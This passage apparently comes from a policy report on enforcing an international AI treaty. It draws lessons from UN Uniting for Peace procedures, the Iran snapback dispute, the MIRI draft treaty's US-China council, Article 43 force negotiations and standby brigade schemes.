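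The procedure starts when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with what appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the Assembly is not in session, any nine members of the Council (originally seven) or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority. The resolution also asked members to keep national units ready to carry out such measures.

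The procedure is weak because the Assembly can only recommend action, and its recommendations, unlike the Security Council's decisions, are not binding. The resolution also lets the Assembly recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a forbidden training run would probably count as a threat to the peace at most. The Assembly could use the procedure to recommend that members stop selling chips to the violator, but could not easily use it to recommend a raid.

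The procedure was used in two crises in the autumn of 1956, with different results. Britain and France, which had attacked Egypt alongside Israel, vetoed action in the Security Council, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire. That same week the Soviet Union sent its army to crush an uprising in Hungary. It vetoed action in the Council, and the Assembly called on it to withdraw. British and French troops were out of Egypt by Christmas, but Soviet troops stayed in Hungary. The Assembly vote was much the same in both cases, but the United States was refusing to help Britain support the pound, and no state had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

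The result in 2022 was closer to that in Hungary in 1956. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against its invasion of Ukraine, but it could not veto the emergency session of the General Assembly that followed. There, 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw, but it did not. An Assembly vote can provide a public determination quickly enough to matter for AI, but any enforcement depends on who is prepared to act on it.

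### Making sanctions return by default

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, negotiators found a way to turn the veto around. Security Council Resolution 2231 suspended the UN's sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. They therefore insisted on a clause that became known as snapback, which the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains:

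1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance".
2. A period of 30 days begins.
3. If the Council adopts a resolution within that time to continue the relief from sanctions, the relief continues.
4. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

Normally a permanent member of the Security Council that opposes sanctions can veto them. Under this clause, opponents needed nine votes to stop the sanctions from taking effect, and any permanent member that favoured sanctions could veto the attempt.

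Britain, France and Germany sent the notification in August 2025. The Council voted twice in September on proposals to extend the sanctions relief, but neither got more than four votes, so no veto was needed to block them. The sanctions returned on 27 September. As a voting procedure, snapback had worked as its designers intended, despite the opposition of two permanent members.

Russia and China denied that it had happened. They argue that the Europeans lost the right to invoke the clause because the United States had left the deal in 2018 and the Europeans had not kept their own side of it. Nearly all the other members of the Council had made a similar argument in 2020, when they held that the United States could not trigger snapback because it had left the deal. Russia and China also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that every restriction ended with it. The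 Russian envoy therefore calls the committee that oversees the sanctions "illegitimate", Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports.

This dispute has continued throughout 2026. In March the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting about the sanctions committee, and agreed to by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September for not complying with its nuclear obligations. The Council put the matter on its agenda the next day, again by 11 votes to 2 (Tehran Times, *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*). A week later Russia and China vetoed a proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions.

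These experts had never started work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates in April, and that the sanctions committee could do nothing because the Council had not agreed on a chair. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but in practice only states that accept the snapback apply them. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Western governments may set up their own monitoring team outside the Council, as they did after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

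Snapback reversed the default only for the decision to restore sanctions. Russia and China could still block the smaller decisions that followed, such as appointing a chair, approving the experts and renewing their mandate. An AI treaty that copied the clause should fill these posts in advance, keep the staff in place until the members vote to remove them, and have no expiry date. The Europeans triggered snapback only seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to end, which gave their opponents a second legal argument.

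It would also have to be faster, because thirty days is almost exactly how long a thousand H100 chips take to reach the MIRI draft's limit.

### The MIRI draft's council of two

Scher and colleagues give their Executive Council most of the important powers. It appoints and can recall the head of the technical body, sets the budget and can amend the agreement. If it finds that a state has broken the rules, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. All these decisions need consensus between its first two members, the United States and China.

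So does a challenge inspection, even when one of the two is the suspect. The draft creates a second obstacle by requiring both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. A government that did not want to be seen voting against an inspection could instead object to one inspector after another, much as Russia and China did with the experts on Iran.

Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention's voting rule is the opposite of theirs. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The suspected state has no vote, so it needs 31 other members to block the inspection. Under the MIRI draft, a suspected state that sits on the council can block an inspection alone. Although the Convention makes inspections harder to block, no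 state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

On a council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser to decide alone. China could then order an inspection of any American site it wanted to learn about. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would reduce the harm, though 20 visits to well-chosen laboratories could still reveal a great deal. A larger council would give the accused some protection against frivolous requests, but it would also raise Gromyko's objection again, since both governments would want to know who controlled the majority.

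The United States and China would probably not both join the agreement unless its council decided by consensus. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. To compensate, their draft lets the United States and China each run their own verification effort and requires the technical body to share everything it learns with both. Either government could therefore be fairly sure that the other was cheating but unable to get the council to say so. In that case, the draft relies on protective actions, which a state can take on "credible evidence" without asking the council first. The council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

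The draft uses the veto much better for permission to train, which American and Chinese inspectors must both give. Disagreement between them stops the training run, whereas disagreement over an inspection protects the suspect. Scher and colleagues mention going further by building AI chips with locks that need continued approval from several governments. If one government withheld its approval, the chips would stop working. This would be a form of snapback that a deadlocked committee could not block, provided nobody found a way to break the locks.

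### Whether any voting rule can bind a great power

A sceptic will reply that the wording of the rule does not matter, because the United States and China can ignore any vote they lose, as the Soviet Union did over Hungary and Russia did over Ukraine.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts much of this but does not treat it as a serious problem. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that, once political leaders understood this, the prospect of a conflict "may be enforcement enough". A treaty would then hardly need a procedure for punishing anyone. But this assumes that leaders already agree about the danger, and with Trump opposing global rules on AI in November 2026, they plainly do not. A treaty has to work even when a government thinks it can win the race and so is not much deterred by the fear of losing.

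The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a stronger counterexample. From 1995, its rulings on trade disputes took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them. In November 2003 it ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union was ready to impose its own tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and within a month President George W. Bush had lifted the steel tariffs. Nobody could have forced him to, but the ruling made retaliation lawful and the United States could not vote to block it, so the country had more to lose by keeping the tariffs.

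This lasted until the United States refused to agree to new judges for the WTO's appeals body, a decision that still needed consensus. By December 2019, the body had too few judges left to hear a case. Russia and China have used the same method against the committee on Iran.

The sceptic's claim is too strong, but only for disputes a great power is willing to lose, such as the one over steel tariffs. A government that expects a new model to give it a decisive military advantage would put up with far more than $2 billion in tariffs, and no voting rule will make it stop. A rule can, however, prevent that government from blocking action by others. A vote that Washington and Beijing could not veto could oblige the Netherlands to stop servicing chipmaking machines, though it would not close a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

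## Negotiating national forces in advance: Article 43 of the UN Charter

No government ever supplied the earmarked contingents described in Article 43 of the UN Charter. But the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on far more than this suggests when they negotiated the details in 1946 and 1947. The points they could not settle would come up again in any treaty that relied on promised national units.

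### From an international army to national contingents

France asked for an international force before the UN existed. At the Paris Peace Conference in February 1919, its delegate Léon Bourgeois wanted the new League of Nations to have troops at its command or, failing that, a permanent military staff to plan operations. The French feared another German attack and did not want to depend on allies who might not send help. US President Woodrow Wilson replied that his public would not accept an international council ordering American troops into distant wars. The British objected too, and France had to settle for a commission that gave military advice. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, the League's Council could recommend what forces each member should contribute against an aggressor, but no member had to send any.

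Between the wars, supporters of an international force turned to aircraft because bombers could reach an aggressor within hours and a few squadrons seemed able to do the work of an army. At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1932, France proposed that states keep their heaviest bombers only if they made them available to the League. Chesterman, following the historian Waqar Zaidi, notes that many plans for a global force really meant the armed services of particular countries, usually the proposer's own, under an international flag. The Economist distrusted French ambitions for this reason, but in 1933 it still called the case for internationalising aviation "overwhelming". The plans also borrowed from the way air forces had controlled distant parts of the European empires.

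The idea of an international force was most popular during the Second World War. In 1944 the American Society of International Law discussed an air force that a world council could use at once, wherever aggression threatened. Enthusiasm had faded by the time officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington a few months later to draft what became the UN Charter. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of an international air force, but the conference compromised on national contingents, the arrangement that became Article 43.

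This compromise made the Charter much easier to sign, because signing did not require any government to give up troops. It also left the difficult questions about the force to later negotiations, in which any government could refuse to agree.

### What the Charter required

Under Article 43, members promise forces to the Security Council, but a member does not owe any particular unit until it has negotiated a special agreement and ratified it under its own constitution. The Council has to begin the negotiations "as soon as possible".

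Under Article 44, before the Council calls on a state without a Council seat to supply troops, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about their use. Canada proposed the article at the San Francisco conference in 1945. The Dutch delegate summed up the principle as "no military action without representation", according to the United Nations' account of the conference.

The drafters did not say how these extra votes would count. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, concludes that contributors would probably have full voting rights, but that nobody knows whether the required majority would rise with the number of voters. If ten contributors joined today's fifteen members and the threshold stayed at nine, nine states could send troops to war against the wishes of the other sixteen, unless a permanent member vetoed the decision. An AI treaty that gives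 contributors a vote should specify how those votes count and whether they raise the required majority.

Article 45 kept part of the idea of an international air force by requiring members to hold national air contingents immediately available for urgent action, within the limits of their special agreements. When Australia asked why the article mentioned only aircraft, the American delegation answered that the agreements could also provide for other rapid forces.

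Under Articles 46 and 47, the Council plans military operations with the help of a Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The Committee is responsible for the "strategic direction" of any forces at the Council's disposal. The Philippines wanted the chiefs of staff of every member to belong to it, but the conference thought a body that large could not make military decisions. The conference also left open who would command the troops. Under Article 47, such questions "shall be worked out subsequently".

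Under Article 106, until enough special agreements were in force for the Council to begin its military work, the five powers were to consult one another about joint action on behalf of the UN. The force could not exist until the five agreed on it, and none of them lost much by waiting because they would be in charge in the meantime.

### What the generals agreed

The Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee to study Article 43 in February 1946. A year later, the Council asked for at least the basic principles by the end of April, and the Committee delivered them on 30 April 1947. The five delegations agreed on 25 of the report's 41 articles and recorded their differences on the other 16. United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces all 41, with notes on which delegations accepted which version.

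Under the agreed articles, the force would consist of ordinary units from national armies, navies and air forces, and members would supply their best trained and equipped ones. It would have to be strong enough for prompt action anywhere in the world, but no stronger. The five permanent members would provide most of it at first. Smaller states could offer facilities instead of troops, and nobody would press a country to enlarge its forces to contribute. Each government would pay for its own contingent's supplies and keep reserves to replace losses.

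The generals also agreed on most of the rules about command. A contingent would stay under the exclusive command of its own government until the Council called for it, and would then come under the Council's "control". The French text used the word for authority and the Russian text the word for subordination, so the three governments may not have meant quite the same thing. Each contingent would keep its national commander and national discipline, and the commander could communicate directly with his government "on all matters".

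These rules were easy to accept because they took little power away from governments. A government that disliked an order from the Security Council could tell its general so, and he would have to choose between the Council and the government that controlled his career. No general faced that choice in 1947.

### What they did not agree

The Soviet Union was alone on most of the 16 disputed articles. The main differences were these:

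| Question | China, France, Britain and the United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the five powers | Comparable overall, with different mixtures of land, sea and air forces | Equal in strength and composition, unless the Council made an exception |
| Bases | A general right to use members' bases (France wanted the agreements to name them) | Rights of passage and other facilities, with a specific agreement each time, and no mention of bases |
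| Location of idle forces | Anywhere the contributing state had a legal right to be (France wanted the agreements to specify the locations) | Inside the contributing state's own borders, except in former enemy countries |
| Withdrawal after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates fixed by the Council | Back home within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decided otherwise |

The first dispute did the most damage. Under the Soviet principle, each of the five permanent members would supply the same number of divisions, bombers and ships of each kind. The weakest member in any category would therefore set the limit for all. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had an aircraft carrier in 1947, so the Council's force would have had none. The Council could make exceptions, but any permanent member could veto them.

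The other four wanted contributions that were comparable in total, so that Britain, for example, might send more ships and fewer soldiers. This would have produced a much more useful force, but the standard was vague because nobody had a formula for comparing a battleship with an infantry division. The Soviet delegation complained that unequal contributions would give some states an advantage, and it was probably right. If the United States supplied most of the long-range aircraft and carriers, the Council could do little at a distance without American help, but it could replace Soviet infantry with another country's.

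The disputes over bases and location had a similar origin. As Levin notes, the Soviet Union feared that forces stationed abroad for the UN would help encircle it. The United States and Britain already had troops and bases around the world. A rule that let idle contingents stay wherever their governments had legal access would have allowed both countries to keep those troops in place and call them UN forces.

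The rule on withdrawal would have determined who could keep an army in another country. Under the majority's text, the Council had to set the date for leaving, and any permanent member could veto a date it disliked. An American force could therefore have stayed for as long as Washington wanted. Under the Soviet text, the troops had to leave unless the Council voted to keep them, so Moscow could have forced them out by vetoing an extension. Seventy years later, the negotiators of the Iran deal faced the same choice about what should happen if the Council failed to agree, when they designed snapback.

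### How large a force?

In late June 1947, the Council asked the Committee for a provisional estimate of the force's total size. The Western delegations gave their figures within a week:

| Estimate | Ground divisions | Aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 |
| Britain | 8–12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |

China accepted the British estimate. The Americans also wanted 84 destroyers and 90 submarines. An American division had about 14,000 men at full strength, so their 20 divisions would have totaled about 280,000 troops, not counting sailors and aircrew.

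The Soviet delegation gave no figures in June, arguing that nobody could estimate the force's size before the Council had settled the principles. However, its delegate had already told the Council that "relatively small armed forces" would be enough. He expected general disarmament to reduce the need for them.

The Soviet argument was stronger than the American one on this point. Because the veto ruled out action against any of the five permanent members, it is hard to see why the Council would have needed 90 submarines and 1,250 bombers. The American planners may have been thinking of the last war or of a possible war with the Soviet Union, and neither explanation would have reassured Moscow.

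### From debate to deadlock

The debate opened at the UN Security Council's *138th Meeting* (1947) on 4 June. *The Expected Combat Role of the United Nations Military Forces* (del Valle, 2021) collects statements from the debate which show that the members shared a basic idea of what the force was for. The American delegate wanted a mobile force that could strike quickly at long range, because he thought stopping an aggressor early was far easier than reversing a conquest. Two days later the Soviet delegate recalled that Germany and Japan had met no proper resistance until it was too late, and he too wanted the UN to be able to restore peace.

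The elected members worried about what the report left out. Australia complained that it gave no total for the force and little guidance on how to negotiate the special agreements. Belgium and Brazil pointed out that it offered no way to deal with aggression by a permanent member, as did China, which was itself a permanent member.

The Council started with the 25 agreed articles and adopted them provisionally between 18 and 30 June, with small amendments and an official interpretation of the article on when the force could be used. It then took up article 11, on the size of the five permanent members' contributions, and got no further. The adopted articles were useless without agreement on those numbers. The Council adjourned the discussion on 15 July, after six weeks, without considering the other disputed articles.

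By the end of July all five delegations, including the Soviet one, had submitted estimates of the force's size to the Military Staff Committee. A subcommittee tried for the rest of the year to reconcile them, and the Committee studied its work for another six months. The Committee's Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), in *Letter Dated 2 July 1948*, then told the Council that the Committee could not complete its review until the Council resolved the disagreements over principles. But the Council had stopped a year earlier because the same five governments disagreed about those principles. Each body could truthfully say that the other had to act next, although no one was waiting for new information.

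The item stayed on the Council's list of pending business until 1997. The Military Staff Committee has never directed any troops. It still exists and met 33 times in 2023, mostly to discuss peacekeeping missions.

### Why nobody signed

The usual explanation is the Cold War, and the 1947 report supports it. In 13 of the 16 disputed articles, the split was essentially between the Soviet Union and the other four, although France sometimes had its own version. The remaining three divided the allies differently. France and China wanted governments to be able to take back their contingents for self-defence or in a national emergency, but the Americans, the British and the Soviets refused. France sided with the Soviet Union on how to help members that could not supply their own troops. Britain and France wanted the Council to be able to appoint separate commanders for land, sea and air forces under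 a supreme commander, while the other three preferred a simpler arrangement. These three disputes seem soluble, so the Committee might well have finished its report without the Cold War.

Governments might still not have signed agreements based on it. The 1990s are a fair test, because the rivalry had eased and the Council had just united against Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait. In a 1992 report, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali wrote that the old obstacles to Article 43 should no longer exist and asked the Council to open negotiations. At least six states spoke in favour, and the UN's special committee on peacekeeping endorsed the request. Del Valle notes that the Council's formal response to the report did not mention it.

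By 1992 the supporters had also changed. Levin identifies Russia as the most enthusiastic permanent member, while the United States and Britain did not publicly support the idea. In 1947 the Americans had asked for the largest force, and the Soviets had wanted to restrict it in almost every way. Russia was now much weaker, and a shared force offered it some influence over how the United States used its power. Governments' enthusiasm for a common force seems to depend a good deal on whether they expect to direct it or be restrained by it.

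Historians have also blamed reluctance to give up command, which explains the 1990s better than 1947. The agreed articles already let each contingent keep its own commander and take instructions from its own government. But the Military Staff Committee would have directed the strategy of every operation, and its members included each power's rivals. During the Gulf War the United States opposed putting the allied forces under the Committee. If it had agreed, Soviet and Chinese officers would have helped direct an operation in which neither country's troops were fighting.

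The permanent members could veto any operation they disliked, but other states could not. Once those states had ratified an agreement, the Council could call for their troops, and Article 44 gave them only one vote among many, so it is not surprising that few of them pressed to sign.

Domestic ratification probably made little difference, since no agreement ever reached a parliament. In the United States, a law of December 1945 required Congress to approve any special agreement, but then allowed the president to supply the promised forces without asking Congress again. Congress might not have approved 20 divisions on those terms, which would have been a harder vote than the one for the Charter itself. For an AI treaty, ratification would mainly cause delay. A force that depended on dozens of agreements, each of which had to pass a legislature, might take years to assemble.

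The lack of an agreed enemy mattered because the founders had designed the force against the kind of aggressor they had just defeated. At San Francisco, Australia spoke of dealing "ruthlessly with any resurgence of Fascism". Even in 1947, the Soviet Union would allow contingents to be stationed abroad only in former enemy countries. But Germany and Japan were under occupation, so the great powers were being asked to contribute to a force against a danger that had passed. They had begun to fear one another, and the force could not be used against any of them.

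None of these explanations is sufficient alone. The Cold War stopped the negotiations in 1947, but their failure to resume after 1990 suggests that the strongest states had come to prefer coalitions authorised by the Council, as in Korea and Kuwait. A willing government could then fight with the UN's approval, under its own generals and without promising to do so again. An Article 43 agreement offered Washington more obligations and less control than such a coalition did.

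Article 43 remains law. Levin finds no good legal ground for treating it as dead, since governments have neglected it without claiming that it no longer binds them. He also thinks the Council could open negotiations by a procedural vote, which needs nine members in favor and which no permanent member could veto. But a permanent member could dispute whether the vote was procedural and veto the decision on that question. It could also veto any deployment of the promised troops.

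### What the comparison offers for AI

Chesterman sees the same hopes in today's proposals to have international experts supervise AI as in the plans for an international air force. Academics, company leaders and the UN Secretary-General have all compared AI with nuclear energy. Chesterman himself argued for an international AI agency in 2021, but by 2025 he doubted that the comparison was strong enough to rely on so heavily.

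He objects on technical grounds that nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of methods and scarce materials, whereas AI covers a huge range of uses. A bomb is expensive to build and difficult to hide, and he expects weaponised AI to be neither. He is right about a finished model, which fits on a few disks, but much less so about the data centre that trains one.

Chesterman also saw no political appetite for an AI body as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. The Stubb and Støre appeal has since revived the idea of an institution, but not one with forces, so his judgement still holds for Article 43 forces.

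Chesterman is less convincing about the role of fear. He writes that people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki when President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, and that AI has produced no comparably visceral evidence of harm. The lack of such evidence may well make governments slower to act. However, the Council gave up on Article 43 less than two years after Hiroshima, while the Baruch Plan was also failing. A disaster can lead governments to negotiate, but they must still agree on what each will contribute.

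I think the most important difference would be scale. Closing a data centre in a cooperative or weak state might take a few hundred inspectors, engineers and police. Contributions of that size would not make any government fear encirclement and would hardly affect the balance of power, so the dispute that blocked agreement on article 11 might never arise.

Inspections under an AI agreement would raise similar disputes over bases and withdrawal. Inspectors living beside a data centre would be a foreign presence on the host's territory and would learn valuable secrets. Washington and Beijing would each want to know where the other's experts would be stationed, what they could take home and when they had to leave. A treaty should set the departure date in advance and require a vote to extend the stay, as the Soviet text did. Otherwise, the host would have good reason to fear that the inspectors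 would never leave.

An AI contingent would also need people who do not work for governments. In 1947, every division and bomber on the list belonged to a state, but many of the engineers who know how to shut down a large training cluster or find copies of a model's weights work for the companies that build these systems. Chesterman points out that the UN is poorly suited to working directly with private companies and often hostile to doing so. A government that promised such a team would have to recruit its own specialists or arrange in advance to borrow them, perhaps from a competitor of the company under investigation.

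The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid Article 43's central weakness by listing each state's contribution in an annex and delaying the treaty's entry into force until enough states had pledged enough personnel. Negotiations would take longer and might fail, but any failure would come before anyone relied on the force.

They would also have to decide whether governments could recall their people in a national emergency, a question that France and China raised. If a dangerous model were spreading across borders, every government would want its best computer security teams at home. With a right of recall, the treaty body would lose them when it most needed them, but without that right many governments would promise only the people they could spare.

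## Keeping forces ready: a permanent UN force and regional standby brigades

After the Article 43 talks stalled, there were two other ways to have forces ready before a crisis. The UN could recruit its own force, or governments could list national units for UN service while keeping the right to refuse each request. Since 1948 governments have rejected nearly every proposal for a UN-recruited force. They have been much more willing to list national units, partly because listing them committed governments to little.

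### Trygve Lie's UN Guard

In the summer of 1948 the UN was trying to supervise a truce between Israel and its Arab neighbours with very few people in the region. On 19 June the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, sent 49 guards to help the UN's mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte. They were volunteers from the UN's staff, and most had worked as security guards at its headquarters, according to a United Nations press release (1948). Bernadotte kept asking for more protection. On 17 September, members of an extremist Zionist group shot him dead in Jerusalem.

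Eleven days later the United Nations (1948) published Lie's plan for a permanent UN Guard. The Guard would have 300 full-time members and a reserve of 500 who lived at home and trained regularly, and it would cost up to $4 million. The guards would carry light personal weapons, protect UN missions, patrol sites that a truce had made neutral and watch over polling stations. They would not be able to arrest anyone or restore order, and they would enter a country only with its consent.

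In his report, Lie ruled out military enforcement because he read the UN Charter as reserving it for Article 43 forces or, until these existed, for the five permanent members. The Security Council has since authorised coalitions to carry out military enforcement instead, so this argument would probably not stop a permanent force today.

Lie had hoped the Guard would grow to several thousand. The U.S. State Department was prepared to support 300 to 500 lightly armed men, and Lie scaled his proposal back to a Field Service of up to 300 and a list of observers whom missions could call on. The General Assembly approved both in November 1949 by 46 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions (United Nations 1949). The Field Service still supplies UN missions with drivers, radio operators and guards, but governments were never worried about staff in these roles.

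Lie made a last attempt in 1952, when he proposed a volunteer reserve of up to 60,000 men to fight aggression. By then he had decided that a full-time legion was impracticable, according to *U.N. Volunteer Reserve*, a newspaper report from that October. The UN committee that examined the proposal thought it deserved further study, but governments never created the reserve.

### Volunteers under UN command

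The idea of a standing force kept some supporters. Oxford Research Group's *The Quest for a United Nations Standing Army* (2018) lists Ronald Reagan among them, because he called for "an army of conscience" at the end of his presidency. The idea's most influential advocate was Brian Urquhart, who had worked on UN peacekeeping for much of his career and had opposed it until the war in Bosnia changed his mind. Militias there were ignoring the Security Council, and governments would not risk their own soldiers to stop them.

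In The New York Review of Books in June 1993, Urquhart proposed a force of volunteers from around the world, trained to fight as well as to keep the peace. Only the Security Council could deploy it, and the Secretary-General would direct it day to day. It would arrive early in a conflict, when a small force might still make a difference, and call on member states' aircraft if it got into trouble. It would not normally fight national armies. Urquhart cited an estimate of $380 million a year for 5,000 light infantry, assuming governments sold the UN surplus equipment below cost.

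The Dutch government drew up a similar plan in 1995 for a brigade of 2,000 to 5,000 UN employees. The brigade would leave each crisis within three months to be free for the next one. The UN might also recruit two people for every post but buy only one set of equipment, which would keep a rested shift ready at all times. But member states would have to supply the transport planes and ships, as well as any reserves to rescue the brigade, so a government that owned the planes could still stop the brigade from deploying by withholding them.

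That September, Canada published its own study, *Towards a Rapid Reaction Capability for the United Nations* (1995), which recommends a "vanguard" of up to 5,000 soldiers, police and civilians, with a permanent headquarters to plan for them. They would come from national units and could deploy only with their governments' approval. The study acknowledges that the UN could not fully rely on such a force. In the long run it favours a Standing Emergency Group of UN volunteers, who could set off within hours of a Security Council decision, but it finds no significant international support for this and recommends only that the UN keep studying it.

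After the Rwandan genocide, Urquhart and others developed a larger proposal, the UN Emergency Peace Service, which would combine soldiers with police, medical staff and relief workers. Its proposed size and estimated cost have grown. Lee, in *At the UN, a Commando Unit to Quickly Stop Genocide is Proposed*, describes a 2006 version with 12,000 people. SBS's *Why we need an emergency peace service* gives 13,500, and Peace Magazine's *Call UN 911* gives 16,000. Democracy Without Borders estimates a start-up cost of $3.5 billion, up from $2 billion in 2006.

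| Proposal | Size | Cost | Response after authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guard, 1948 | 300, plus 500 in reserve | Up to $4 million | No figure |
| Urquhart's volunteer force, 1993 | 5,000 | $380 million a year | Immediate |
| Dutch brigade, 1995 | 2,000–5,000 | $300 million a year ($380 million in the Canadian study), plus at least $500 million for equipment | Days, not months |
| Canadian Standing Emergency Group, 1995 | Not fixed | No estimate of its own | Hours |
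| Emergency Peace Service, 2006 | 12,000 | $2 billion to start, then $900 million a year | 48 hours |
| Emergency Peace Service, later versions | 13,500–16,000 | $3–3.5 billion to start, then $1.5 billion a year | Immediate |

Lie denied his guards the power of arrest, but Notre Dame News' *Johansen argues for standing U.N. force to prevent genocide* describes an Emergency Peace Service that could arrest and hold suspects and gather evidence of crimes against humanity. The World Economic Forum's *Why the world needs an emergency peace service* (2015) says the service could not handle large-scale enforcement or even medium-intensity combat.

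Supporters brought the proposal to the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. The Transnational's *Let's Give Peace A Better Chance With A 'UN 112/ 911'* (2024) reports that a civil society forum had selected it from 40 proposals on peace and security. Governments did not include it in the pact they adopted that September.

### Lists of national units and the refusals over Rwanda

The UN first tried to list national units after the Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950. A Collective Measures Committee of fourteen states asked governments which units they could keep ready. Most governments expressed general support, and several pointed out that their troops were already in Korea or committed to NATO. The UN never assembled a force as a result.

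Under the Standby Arrangements System, which began in 1993, the UN asked governments for more detail. A government could submit a list of what it might send, or sign a memorandum specifying equipment, response times and conditions. Either way, it could refuse any request. By May 1994, 19 governments had listed about 31,000 troops.

The genocide in Rwanda had begun the month before. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country, but after Rwandan soldiers murdered ten of the Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent and the Security Council cut the mission to 270. On 17 May the Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali asked the 19 governments for help, and none agreed to send soldiers. The killing ended in July, before most of the reinforcements arrived.

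None of the 19 had broken a promise, because they had promised only to consider a request. The Bush School of Government and Public Service's *Creating a Rapid Reaction UN Peace Force* (2024) estimates that an immediate response might have cost $300 million. The delay led to more than 800,000 deaths and billions of dollars in relief spending.

Supporters of a standing force often use Rwanda as their main example. It is a good example for May 1994 but a weaker one for April, when the Security Council was withdrawing troops it already had there. The Council would presumably have withdrawn a volunteer brigade under its control as well, or never have sent it.

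In January 1995, Boutros-Ghali suggested that the UN consider a rapid reaction force. The Security Council's response the next month did not specifically mention the idea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force*. The Council's first priority was to improve the standby arrangements, although Boutros-Ghali had just warned that these gave "no guarantee that troops will be provided for a specific operation".

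The lists grew, and by 1998 nearly 70 states had put 88,000 personnel on standby, according to EarthAction's *A United Nations That Can Prevent Mass Murder* (1998). In 2002 the UN added a level for units that could leave within 30 to 90 days, but by 2005 only Jordan and Uruguay had joined it. A British minister had explained the reluctance in Parliament in 1997, saying he feared that earmarking specific troops would limit Britain's choice of what to send and might affect its other operations (Hansard, 1997). The UN replaced the system with a new register in 2015, and governments still decide case by case whether to send troops.

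### Multinational brigades

In 1996 Denmark joined Austria, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden in setting up the Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). They planned for at least two countries to offer each kind of unit, so that if one refused, another could fill the gap. The brigade of up to 5,000 troops would leave 15 to 30 days after governments agreed to send it and stay for six months at most.

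SHIRBRIG sent about 1,700 people to monitor the truce between Ethiopia and Eritrea. They were ready in January 2001, four months after the Security Council had authorised the larger mission. The brigade later supplied headquarters staff and planners for missions in Liberia and Sudan, but its members never deployed all of it, and they closed it in 2009. Saclaga (2021), in *A Rapid Reaction Force for the United Nations*, treats the brigade as a failure by the medium-sized powers that had championed it. Duplicate units were a sensible protection against one reluctant government, but most members were European countries with similar interests and often the same commitments elsewhere, so when one was reluctant, the others were likely to be reluctant too.

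The brigade's permanent planning staff of about fifteen officers was probably its most useful part. They studied likely trouble spots and could form the core of a mission's headquarters. In 2003 their shared running costs were $450,000, excluding salaries, which the officers' governments paid.

The European Union went further in keeping troops ready. Since 2007 it has aimed to have two Battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each on call for six months at a time, and to get them to a crisis within ten days of a decision to send them. It has never sent one. All the member governments must agree to a deployment, and the countries on call pay most of the cost. When the UN asked the EU for troops in eastern Congo in late 2008, Britain and Germany were leading the groups on call, and neither wanted to go.

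The EU has since built a Rapid Deployment Capacity of up to 5,000 troops, with modified Battlegroups at its core, and declared it operational in 2025. The new force is larger and its makeup can vary with the crisis, but governments must still agree unanimously to send it.

The African Union (AU) planned the African Standby Force as five regional brigades of about 5,000 each. In a genocide, troops were supposed to arrive within 14 days. The AU's founding treaty also gives it the unusual power to intervene in a member state without that state's consent in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the AU authorised 5,000 troops to protect civilians in Burundi. Burundi's president threatened to fight them, and the other African leaders dropped the plan the next month.

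Regional organisations have had more success when the host wanted help. At Mozambique's request, southern African states sent standby troops to the north of the country in 2021 to fight Islamist insurgents. Rwanda, under its own agreement with Mozambique, had already sent a thousand soldiers and police.

| Scheme | What governments pledged | What existed | What the organisation used |
|---|---|---|---|
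| Collective Measures Committee | Mostly general support | Written replies | Nothing |
| UN Standby Arrangements System | 88,000 personnel by 1998 | A register of national units | Whatever governments released; no troops from the 19 for Rwanda in May 1994 |
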